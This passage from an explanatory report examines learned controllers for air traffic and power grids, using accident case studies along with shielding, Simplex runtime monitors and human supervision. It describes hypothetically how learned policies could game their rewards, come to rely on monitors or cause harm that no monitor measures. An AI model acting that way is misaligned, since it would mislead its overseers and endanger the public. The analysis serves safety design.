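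There are no reports of SMART doing any of these things or reward hacking in any other way. The published figures could not show whether it had, because each of the harmful plans described here would also produce a good average. Even if SMART itself only forecasts, there is still a risk if the FAA judges managers or its supplier by minutes saved per rerouted flight, because they then have a reason to choose the reroutes that raise that figure.

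The FAA could still test SMART fairly by switching off its recommendations at some centres on randomly chosen days, recording what it would have advised, and comparing total delay, sector loads and controllers' workload with those on the other days. Random selection matters because managers usually have a reason for declining a recommendation, so the flights they leave alone are not a fair comparison for the ones they move.

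### How a planning error could affect safety

SMART cannot turn one aircraft towards another, because it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that controllers use to track aircraft near airports and between them, and a controller still has to separate every flight it reroutes. A planning error can therefore affect separation only through congestion and workload. If SMART underestimates the traffic heading for a sector, then a few hours later more aircraft may arrive than the controllers can comfortably handle. The controllers then have less time to look for conflicts and may not notice one until the alarm sounds with a minute or two left.

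Controllers will usually see the traffic building up and ask for aircraft to wait elsewhere, which turns a safety problem into a delay. This is harder when the sector is short of staff or when something else fails at the same time.

On 13 November, three days after the national extension, radar data and radio communications became unreliable at facilities across the country, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. The timing led to speculation about SMART. Duffy replied that the tool could not have played any part because it has no connection to STARS or ERAM (Ryan, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in old telecommunications equipment. CBS News' sources traced the failure to a network update that caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted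 thousands of flights*, 2026). The investigation was still open that evening, but nothing so far points to SMART.

More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA halted departures, and at least 827 flights had diverted by early evening. If the traffic plan had filled every sector to its limit that afternoon, controllers would have had less room to deal with the outage.

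## Accidents and failures of automated control

Official investigators have documented six failures in trading, aviation and power supply, none of which involved a learned policy gaming its reward. In five, software or equipment followed fixed rules that people had written, and in the sixth, managers gamed a safety measure. SMART and ACAS X are still too new or too little used to have much of a safety record, so these older cases are the best evidence of what automated control does when its rule, signal or backup is wrong, and a learned policy would also depend on all three.

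### The 2010 Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, major US share indices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two US financial regulators traced the fall to an investment firm's sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. According to a summary of the official report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the firm set a program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

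The program used trading volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. This is often reasonable, because a large sale usually moves the price less when many contracts are changing hands. But a contract counts towards volume each time it is resold. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then raise volume to 40,000 a minute by reselling contracts to one another, the program sells 3,600 in the following minute, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared.

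The program started selling at 2:32. Bad news from Europe had already cut the value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis by more than half since the morning. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell very rapidly, probably bought the first batch. They seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so at 2:41 they began to sell too. As volume rose, the program sold faster, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, while the price dropped another 1.7%.

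Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. The program alone sold 35,000. The firm had sold a similar amount once before, using human traders and programs that accounted for price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with 20 minutes this time.

An automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped the fall by suspending trading for five seconds. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the safeguard operates when a chain of automatic orders is about to move the price by more than a set amount, which for the E-Mini was 6 points, or about 0.6%. During the pause, traders could enter or cancel orders but none went through, and an auction then set a new starting price. Buyers returned and the price rose. The selling program carried on until 2:51 because its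 formula did not depend on whether the price was rising or falling.

Other common indicators were misleading too. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), by a Securities and Exchange Commission official, notes that the number of orders close to the current price stayed stable for most of the day and the gap between buying and selling prices stayed narrow. But orders further from the current price were disappearing. Total orders to buy E-Minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 a few minutes later.

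The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had programs that paused after a sudden price move so that staff could check for errors. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. Orders went through at placeholder prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. Shares in the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble briefly lost 36%. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60% away from those at 2:40, but people who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

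Of the six cases, this one is closest to reward hacking. The firm presumably wanted to reduce its risk without selling at absurd prices, and its program met the volume target without achieving this. The program's own sales also helped to raise the volume that set its pace, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law. Unlike an optimiser, however, the program did not search for ways to score better. A program trained on the same target might have learned to raise volume deliberately.

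Researchers still disagree about how much of the crash the program caused. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* gives evidence that a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in linked markets together helped cause the crash. Such a breakdown would have left the firm dependent on buyers in one market. The US government later alleged that a trader's deceptive orders had also contributed.

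### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft appeared to be pitching up too steeply. MCAS relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. A Lion Air flight from Jakarta crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The failure of a single sensor triggered MCAS in both crashes, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020).

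On the Lion Air flight, the sensor's reading was too high, so MCAS moved the horizontal surface at the tail to lower the nose. The pilots corrected this with nose-up commands. With a working sensor, lowering the nose would have reduced the reading and MCAS would have stopped. The faulty reading stayed high, so MCAS acted again. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2020) counts 24 nose-down commands. About 54 seconds before the crash, the captain handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The force on the control column eventually reached 103 pounds (about 47 kilograms).

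The same reading also made the problem harder to diagnose. It triggered a false stall warning, which shakes the control column, while the crew was handling several other alerts and six changes of direction to avoid other traffic. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor failed immediately after take-off. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes four nose-down commands in response to its false readings.

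KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, examined why the design had passed certification. According to its list of contributing factors, reproduced by Aviation Safety Network, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Based on those assumptions and an incomplete review of the other cockpit effects, the design's reliance on a single sensor met every certification requirement. The design in effect relied on pilots as the backup, and the analysis overestimated what they could do.

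Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add flight manual instructions for stopping unwanted movement of the tail surface. The second crash happened four months later. Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide for 20 months while they and Boeing made changes, according to Flightradar24.

Investigators disagreed about how much MCAS was to blame. The Ethiopian report named MCAS's repeated commands as the probable cause. The NTSB, the US investigator, accepted that these commands were part of the cause but objected to a draft that treated MCAS as the only cause, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*.

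The design needed a check on the signal, such as a comparison with the sensor on the other side of the aircraft. A better objective would not have prevented either crash, because lowering a dangerously high nose is a sensible aim. A learned controller would not necessarily learn to compare the sensors during training. If the simulated sensors never failed, a policy that relied on one sensor would earn as much reward as a policy that compared two.

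### The Iberian blackout of 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage had risen too high. The readings were correct when the blackout began. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A power plant that disconnects can no longer absorb reactive power. Its disconnection also leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage further.

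Power plants disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, because high voltage can damage them. In a hypothetical example, ten plants have limits 1 kilovolt apart, the lowest at 436 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.5 kilovolts. When the voltage reaches 436 kilovolts, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 437.5. That exceeds the second plant's limit, so it disconnects too and the voltage rises to 439. The other eight soon disconnect in the same way. If each disconnection raised the voltage by only half a kilovolt, only the first plant would disconnect.

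The sequence that led to the Iberian blackout began with swings in voltage and power across the grid. Some generators in Spain then rapidly reduced their output or disconnected. ENTSO-E's timeline of the final collapse includes the loss of 355 megawatts in the province of Granada at 12:32:57, a little over 1% of the load Spain then lost. Rising voltage disconnected more plants, including many solar and wind farms. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* adds that protective electronics also disconnected rooftop solar panels.

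Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the whole cascade lasted about 90 seconds. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, the entire load in both countries. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A small area of southern France was briefly affected, but there was no noticeable disturbance in the rest of Europe.

Cutting off groups of customers, the usual emergency measure, would have helped little because it reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

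The panel of 49 experts that investigated the blackout found several interacting causes. Those listed by ENTSO-E include gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and differences in how voltage was regulated. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denied any wrongdoing.

A power plant that disconnects at its limit protects its equipment, as its owner intended. The error is that its settings respond only to conditions at that plant and don't account for how disconnecting affects other plants. Learned controllers could repeat this error on a larger scale if each were rewarded only for the condition of its own plant. Testing one controller on an otherwise healthy grid would not reveal the problem.

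### The 2023 failure at NATS

NATS, the UK air traffic provider and a partner in Project Bluebird, processed flight plans with software designed to stop when it encountered a problem. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday at one of the busiest times of the year, the system received a plan whose route included two distant waypoints with the same name, and it failed to work out which part of the flight was in UK airspace. It stopped to avoid giving controllers data that might be wrong. The backup system took over, received the same plan and stopped for the same reason.

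ADS's *CAA to launch independent review of NATS technical issue* (2023) reports that staff then had to enter flight plans by hand. This was much slower, so NATS had to restrict the number of flights. Controllers could still keep the aircraft they were handling apart, and the harm was disruption. Aviation News Online's *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* estimates that 700,000 passengers were affected. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and another 300,000 had shorter delays.

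The disruption lasted longer because engineers had trouble finding and fixing the fault. An independent panel examined the response in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). According to Newswav's *Engineer's password problem contributed to air traffic control failure* (2024), a junior engineer on site began checks as soon as the system failed. Staff contacted a more senior engineer 34 minutes later, but that engineer was working remotely, and the system's design made it hard to verify the engineer's password.

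A second copy of a system protects against a broken computer, but not against a fault in the software or the input. Two copies of a learned policy would have the same weakness. They would also be less likely to stop, because a policy that exploits its reward produces no error.

### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev was carrying more than 40 schoolchildren to Spain. The only controller on duty noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. At about the same time, the collision avoidance systems (TCAS) on the two aircraft advised the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend.

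The German investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), includes in its appendices a timeline of the last minute before the Tupolev and the 757 collided. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They descended, and so did the crew of the 757, who were following TCAS. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an advisory to climb faster. The collision, at 34,890 feet, killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

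Either solution would probably have worked by itself. TCAS had chosen compatible manoeuvres for the two aircraft, but they were safe only if both crews followed them. The controller's plan would work only if the 757 stayed level. Because TCAS works independently of air traffic control, the two plans were not coordinated.

A clear rule about which instruction to follow could have prevented the collision. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that investigators found international regulations on this point ambiguous, and that countries and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. They argued that the design of TCAS requires pilots to follow its advice. They also blamed the controller, the Tupolev's pilots, and the Swiss air traffic provider Skyguide, which accepted that it had not run its training and safety management properly.

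In the Überlingen accident, the Tupolev's crew needed to obey their automated equipment, whereas the 737 MAX crews needed to disable an automated system. Always giving people the final say, or always giving it to machines, would have failed in one of these accidents. Crews need to know in advance which systems they must obey and which they may overrule, because they will not have time to work it out during an emergency.

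### Misclassified errors at Dallas-Fort Worth

The misreporting of controller errors at the approach control facility for Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport involved no software failure. Managers there decided whether a controller was at fault after each suspected loss of separation. Scovel (2008), in *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON*, reported the findings of an investigation he led as inspector general of the US Department of Transportation. Managers had misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007, blaming 39 on pilots and recording 23 as "non-events". The 62 included 52 controller errors, of which 15 were in the two most serious categories.

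Managers often did this by choosing convenient evidence. The facility had three radar sensors, whose readings for the same event could differ by up to 300 feet. The minimum vertical separation was 1,000 feet, and an event counted as a controller error if the aircraft were less than 90% of that distance, or 900 feet, apart. If the sensor that supplied the controller's screen showed two aircraft 800 feet apart and another showed them 1,050 feet apart, a manager could use the second reading to record that nothing had happened. In other cases, managers closed an investigation on the grounds that controllers and pilots had coordinated before the aircraft got too close, although recordings showed that they had done so only afterwards.

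This was the facility's second way of undercounting errors. An earlier investigation, reported in 2005, had found that since 1996 supervisors had relied on controllers' own accounts instead of replaying the recordings. After that report, managers carried out the required investigations but misclassified the results. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, language models likewise adapted old loopholes to new rules.

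The checks on the managers failed as well. The FAA had promised two years of unannounced inspections, but the last one was in June 2005, four months after the first report. It then let the facility assess itself, and the facility reported "100% compliance". The local quality assurance manager was supposed to catch classification errors, but worked for the managers who had an interest in a low count and wrote that person's performance reviews.

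Investigators compared Dallas with similar facilities. Between March and July 2007, 8 of the 32 events that Dallas had blamed on pilots (25%) were really controller errors, compared with 14 of 533 (about 3%) elsewhere. If Dallas had shared the national rate, the chance of finding eight or more would have been a few in a million.

Scovel concluded that the misclassification was intentional, but could not establish a motive. He found no evidence that performance pay had contributed. Raises depended on the whole FAA meeting at least 27 of 30 targets, and Dallas was one of more than 125 such facilities, so its managers could hardly have affected the result. The Office of Special Counsel, a US agency that handles whistleblower complaints, went further and said the aim was to record fewer controller errors. The low count did bring some recognition in August 2007, when the FAA named Dallas the large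 facility of the year in its region, an award based partly on the number of errors.

Nobody died as a result, and investigators noted that no accident had ever been attributed to a Dallas controller. But the records made dangerous events look harmless or like somebody else's fault. At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction for errors that controllers had made. An engineer who used the same records to train or test a controller program would have taught it that some serious losses of separation were acceptable.

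The FAA removed the facility's manager and assistant manager. According to AIN's *Washington Report* (2008), it also brought forward the installation of software that automatically detects losses of separation. This makes it much harder to record a real loss as a non-event. It would do less about the 39 events that managers blamed on pilots, because a person still has to decide who was at fault. So Scovel also recommended that quality assurance staff stop reporting to the managers whose work they check.

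### How the cases compare

| Case | Speed of harm | Visible to operators? | Spread | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Minutes | Falling prices were, but the loss of buyers was harder to see | From one futures contract to over 300 shares and funds | Most prices within about 20 minutes |
| 737 MAX | Minutes | Crews noticed the nose dropping, but had many conflicting alerts | One aircraft at a time, with the same design across the fleet | None for the 346 dead; 20 months for the fleet |
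| Iberian blackout | About 90 seconds | Yes, but too late to respond | Two countries | 12 to 16 hours |
| NATS | Hours | The stoppage was, but its cause was not | About 700,000 passengers | Manual work kept a reduced service running |
| Überlingen | Under a minute | Pilots heard both instructions; the controller did not know about one | Two aircraft | None |
| Dallas-Fort Worth | Years of hidden risk, with no accident | Known locally, but hidden from FAA headquarters | One facility, with false figures passed to the FAA | The FAA could correct the records if recordings survived |

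The Flash Crash and the blackout both developed faster than most people could respond. A five-second trading pause ended the worst of the crash, but nothing stopped the blackout, so speed did not determine how much harm each failure caused. The exchange could suspend trading because buyers and sellers lose little by waiting a few seconds, but nobody can suspend a flight or the demand for electricity in the same way.

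Passengers suffered in the NATS failure, but everyone knew that the system had stopped, so staff could switch to manual work at once. In Dallas, nothing appeared to be wrong, and undercounting continued in one form or another for about a decade. Reward hacking could easily resemble the Dallas case, because it raises the figure that supervisors watch.

How far a failure spread depended on what the parts of a system shared. The two NATS systems shared software and input, 737 MAX aircraft shared a design, and Spanish power plants shared a grid. A fleet of learned controllers would probably share all three, since a supplier would normally install the same trained policy everywhere. The supplier could correct a fault everywhere with one update, but until then the same conditions could cause trouble at every site.

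### The limits of accident reports

Accident reports cover only failures, so engineers cannot calculate failure rates from them alone. Suppose 1,000 systems rely on a single sensor, and two of them crash. Both reports would list the single sensor as a cause, which might suggest that the design is nearly always fatal, though the other 998 had no accident. To estimate the risk, engineers would need to know how many such systems were in use, for how long, and how often a sensor failed without causing harm.

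Successes are also much less likely than failures to leave a record. The Überlingen report describes one collision in which a crew did not follow TCAS, but most encounters in which TCAS kept aircraft apart have no comparable report. The NATS case also doesn't show how often a backup has taken over without disruption. Someone who read only accident reports would tend to underestimate how well existing safeguards work.

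The Dallas investigators avoided part of this problem by checking other facilities and reviewing hundreds of hours of recordings. But the FAA normally destroyed radar data after 45 days, so they could not verify at least one suspected error. The panel investigating the Iberian blackout also had serious difficulty obtaining good data from several Spanish network and generating companies, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

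Investigators can establish that a chain of events is possible, but their judgment of which event mattered most is less reliable. They know the outcome, which makes warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. Experts disputed the causes of both the Flash Crash and the Ethiopian crash. Engineers also cannot rerun a real event such as a blackout to test a proposed cause, as they can with a simulation.

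The absence of reward hacking from these reports is weak evidence that learned controllers would be safe. Very few of them have had direct authority over aircraft or power grids, so investigators have had little opportunity to find one at fault.

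## Hard limits, fallback controllers and human supervisors

The NATS backup failed because it ran the same software on the same flight plan, and Boeing's design relied on pilots to correct a fault they could not diagnose in time. A learned controller would need better protection. Its designers can limit harm during training, check each command and block dangerous ones, hand control to a simpler program when danger is near, or have a person supervise.

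### Limits on average harm

Constrained training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost stays within a limit. The cost might be the number of seconds that aircraft spend too close together. Many algorithms do this by maximising

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where J_R is the expected reward of policy π, J_C is its expected cost, d is the limit and λ is a penalty. Training raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Designers therefore choose a limit, and training works out the penalty needed to meet it.

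However, λ responds only to the average, so a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs, as *SteinGate* (2026) warns. The policy described earlier met its budget even though one run in ten reached four times that amount.

A policy can also meet the limit by doing very little. On Tetteh and Fleming's simplest navigation task, the only algorithm that met the limit earned a reward of 2.9, while three of the others earned about 25. In the worst tenth of runs, it still scored slightly worse on safety than those three, so giving up most of the reward had not made it safer in those runs.

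Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards on this task, using a newer algorithm and a cost limit of 25. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27, but the average cost of the worst tenth of runs rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen hazards, the reward fell to 7 and that cost reached 397. They trained only one policy at each level, and the result for two hazards did not fit the pattern. But if air traffic behaves similarly, an operator who gradually added flights could see steady performance while the worst days became several times more dangerous.

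The limits mentioned earlier, on the worst outcomes instead of the average, can sometimes be added to standard learning algorithms such as PPO. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and Saglam, 2025) describes one way to do this.

### Blocking individual commands

A shield checks every command before it takes effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a version that lists the available actions at each step and removes any that would violate a safety rule. The program then chooses from the rest. For an aircraft, the list might be a 10-degree left turn, a 10-degree right turn, and no change. If turning left would make a loss of separation unavoidable, the shield removes that option, however much reward it would bring.

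*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shielding in a small grid world where an agent could slip into lava. The shield calculated the risk of every action in every situation and blocked actions whose risk was above a threshold, either 1% or 0.1%. Shielded agents earned a high reward early in training and broke the safety rule only a few times. An agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training.

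Engineers can calculate every risk in a small grid but not in a busy sector. They can instead work out the safe manoeuvres for each pair of aircraft, but these may conflict when a third aircraft is nearby. Suppose one aircraft can avoid a second only by turning right and a third only by turning left. No manoeuvre then avoids both. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) offers a safety guarantee only for pairs and describes finding such conflicts in advance as an open problem.

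The simulated air taxis flew over the San Francisco Bay Area, had to stay 1,500 feet apart and could not stop in mid-air. In one scenario, eight aircraft merged into a single corridor. In the other, 16 aircraft flew along two crossing corridors. The table compares three ways of training the program, with 25 runs of each scenario. "Too close" is the share of recorded moments at which aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart.

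| Training | Too close, merging | Too close, crossing | Travel time, merging | Travel time, crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety filter | 0.055% | 0.058% | 676 s | 987 s |
| Safety filter | 0.042% | 0.129% | 618 s | 781 s |
| Safety filter and a penalty for crowding | 0.021% | 0.056% | 451 s | 661 s |

Training with the filter made flights faster in both scenarios, but where the corridors crossed, it more than doubled the time that aircraft spent too close together. Several aircraft also came within range of one another more often, in 3.8% of recorded moments compared with 2.1%. The program may have learned to leave collision avoidance to the filter, which could not guarantee safety in a group. The penalty for crowding discouraged these situations and produced the best results for both safety and speed, although some aircraft still came too close.

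Adding a filter only after training can also reduce performance. When Choi and colleagues flew three small drones through shared waypoints, the program trained with a filter finished in 13 seconds. A program given the filter only after training took 25 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint and the drone had to go round again. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not reduce the best achievable performance if the program trains with the same filter it will use in service.

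### Switching to a simpler controller

A runtime monitor can let the learned controller work freely until danger is near, then replace it with a backup. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this design, called Simplex, to 1998. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup that engineers can verify, a monitor that detects danger, and a switch between the two controllers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

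The backup should be simpler than the main controller and different in design, so that the two do not fail together as the NATS systems did. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that shared design faults are common in components that learn.

The standards organisation ASTM International turned this design into a standard for aircraft, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Nagarajan and colleagues describe three of the ideas behind the revision:

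- The monitor, switch and backup must meet the same level of assurance that the main controller's job would require. A learned controller doing a safety-critical job therefore needs safety-critical protection around it.
- For every situation in which the main controller operates, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the system safe. If engineers have shown that the backup can separate only 12 aircraft, the learned controller may not accept a thirteenth.
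- The monitor must act while the backup still has time to work, but it should not switch back and forth repeatedly when conditions hover near the threshold.

ASTM wrote its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) for drones, but says it may also suit aviation ground systems. The standard allows developers to upgrade the main controller after approval with few changes to the certification. However, Pan and colleagues found that a larger network could suddenly switch from merging a car to parking it on the ramp. After such an upgrade, a monitor would still guard against collisions, but it would not detect new ways of delaying people.

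No simple manoeuvre like pulling up is safe for a whole sector of air traffic. One alternative is to keep a complete safe plan in reserve. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. In simulations of groups of F-16 fighters, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control sometimes gave unsafe commands. Kent and colleagues' planning program similarly tests each plan against 15 minutes of lost communication. If every plan passes that test, aircraft can continue with the last plan while controllers take over.

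A monitor can also check how uncertain the policy is. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, added small disturbances to a separation program's observations and used random variations of its network to estimate its uncertainty. This significantly improved safety in simulated traffic with unfamiliar conditions. It would probably help less against reward hacking, because a policy that has exploited the same loophole thousands of times in training is unlikely to show uncertainty about it.

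### How early a monitor must act

Suppose two jets at the same altitude are flying straight at each other at 450 knots each. They are 25 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, or one mile every 4 seconds, so they will breach the 5-mile separation minimum in 80 seconds.

At this speed, one jet banking at 25 degrees takes about 40 seconds to change its heading by 45 degrees, and the distance between the jets keeps shrinking for some time after that. By simple geometry, the turn must begin while the jets are still 18 miles apart, 52 seconds before the breach would occur. The other steps use up most of the remaining time.

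| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next radar update | 6 |
| Give the instruction by radio | 3 |
| Crew begins the turn | 17 |
| Turn takes effect | 52 |
| Total | 78 |

The radio figure is close to the 2.8-second average that the FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* give for transmissions at five of the busiest US approach facilities. The 17-second figure is a plausible average for a crew.

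The monitor therefore has only 2 seconds to spare and must act almost as soon as the jets are 25 miles apart. If it waits for a second radar update to confirm the conflict, the total rises to 84 seconds and the aircraft lose separation. If a controller spends 15 seconds checking the monitor's recommendation, the total is 93 seconds, so the monitor must act when the jets are just over 28 miles apart. Changing altitude would be quicker. At 2,000 feet per minute, an aircraft climbs or descends the required 1,000 feet in 30 seconds, which cuts the original total to 56 seconds.

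*Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts* derives a way to calculate the separation a turn will achieve, given the aircraft's limited turn rate. Its program would act after a longer-range planner had failed but before TCAS had to. The calculation is much more precise than what is known about how people will respond. Wüstenbecker, Renkhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis and prediction of pilot response time to air traffic control clearances*, describe pilots' response times as an uncertainty that new automated systems must adapt to. If designers use the average response time, many crews will take longer. The controller's own delay is even harder to measure because, as *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* notes, operational records do not show when a controller notices a conflict.

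Designers can allow for slow responses by making the monitor act earlier, but it will then interrupt more often when there is no danger. Many pairs of aircraft that are 35 miles apart and converging are due to turn or change altitude anyway. Each needless intervention disrupts traffic and gives staff a reason to ignore the next one.

### Policies that rely on the monitor

A policy trained with a monitor can learn to rely on it. Suppose closer spacing earns more reward, and the monitor always steps in before a loss of separation. The policy then never incurs the penalty for a loss of separation, so training doesn't discourage it from spacing aircraft right up to the monitor's threshold.

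The backup will eventually fail, and the more often the learned controller relies on it, the sooner that is likely to happen. Suppose the switch to the backup fails once in every 10,000 attempts. With the same monitor and backup, engineers can expect one failure in 10,000 years if the controller needs the backup once a year, but one about every 14 months if it needs the backup once an hour.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether programs come to depend on a monitor. They trained 880 programs to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, then ran them with the monitor on and off. The table shows the results for one type of monitor and one learning algorithm.

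| Task | Penalty for triggering the monitor | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Some programs depended heavily on the monitor while others with the same training did not, apparently by chance. A penalty for triggering the monitor made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it. Across the experiments, programs that trained without a monitor but lost points for breaking a safety rule were consistently among the best when tested without a monitor. Engineers can train that way only in a simulator, because the program learns by breaking the rule.

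*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly found that when researchers removed the shield after training, the agent that had trained without one did better than all those that had trained with one. Deducting 100 points for every blocked action did not close the gap, possibly because the deduction applies to an action that could cause a violation several steps later, so the agent has less chance to learn what the violation itself is.

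Relying on a monitor can also be useful. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), programs learned to control simple machines with as few commands as possible. Removing the monitor and its penalty shortened the time between commands by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 and made two of the three machines less steady. Relying on a monitor to wait longer between commands is reasonable if the monitor practically never fails, but in air traffic control a radar outage could disable it just when traffic is hardest to manage.

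Operators can check whether the policy depends on the monitor by running the policy in a simulator with the monitor off. They can also count how often the monitor intervenes during live operation. If the count rises but traffic does not, the policy is probably operating closer to its limits. But the count is a poor training target, because a policy could achieve a low count by keeping aircraft just outside the threshold.

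### Harm that no monitor measures

A program can cause a lot of harm without triggering a monitor. If the monitor checks only the distance between aircraft, the program could hold flights on the ground all day or send them on long detours through the next sector. It could also flood pilots with radio instructions, as Carvell and colleagues' program did. On a power grid, a monitor that checks only the load on each line would not detect a program that leaves the whole grid one fault away from collapse.

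However many monitors engineers add, the Simplex design also needs a point at which to switch and a backup that can correct the problem. It suits sudden dangers such as a collision or an overload, but not harm that builds up slowly. If a traffic program gives small airports slightly longer delays every day for a year, there is no single moment at which a monitor should switch to the backup, and switching would not give passengers their time back. Regular reviews of who bears the delay would be more useful.

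### People as the backup

A human supervisor might notice harm that nobody wrote into a formula. The ASTM standard allows a person to act as the backup, and in one of its examples a pilot can disengage a learning autopilot or take hold of the controls. If a person is the backup, the rule about covering every situation should apply to them too, so they must be able to notice the fault and keep the system safe afterwards.

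Flow managers could often intervene in time, because they have hours to compare plans. In the example of the two jets, a controller would have about 2 seconds to act, so human supervision would offer almost no protection. A controller could also be unable to take over from a failed program because the sector has become too busy, for example if the program was handling 25 aircraft and a controller can safely handle 15. Under the standard's rule, the operator would have to limit traffic to 15 aircraft or find another backup, and would lose much of the program's benefit.

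Even with enough time, supervisors may not notice the fault. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on this and concluded that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. Imperfect decision aids also led people to miss problems the aids did not flag and to follow wrong advice. Both experts and novices made these errors, and practice, training and instructions did not eliminate them. The review predates today's learned controllers, so it does not show how often an air traffic controller would accept a plan that exploited the program's reward. But such a plan could be especially convincing, because it scores well on whatever measure the program displays.

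Mussi and colleagues describe how too much trust in a program's recommendations could cause a blackout. In an emergency, an operator who relies on them might not take the manual action needed to relieve an overloaded line, and the failure could then spread. Mussi and colleagues add that current decision aids often give people more monotonous monitoring to do, which makes it harder to stay engaged.

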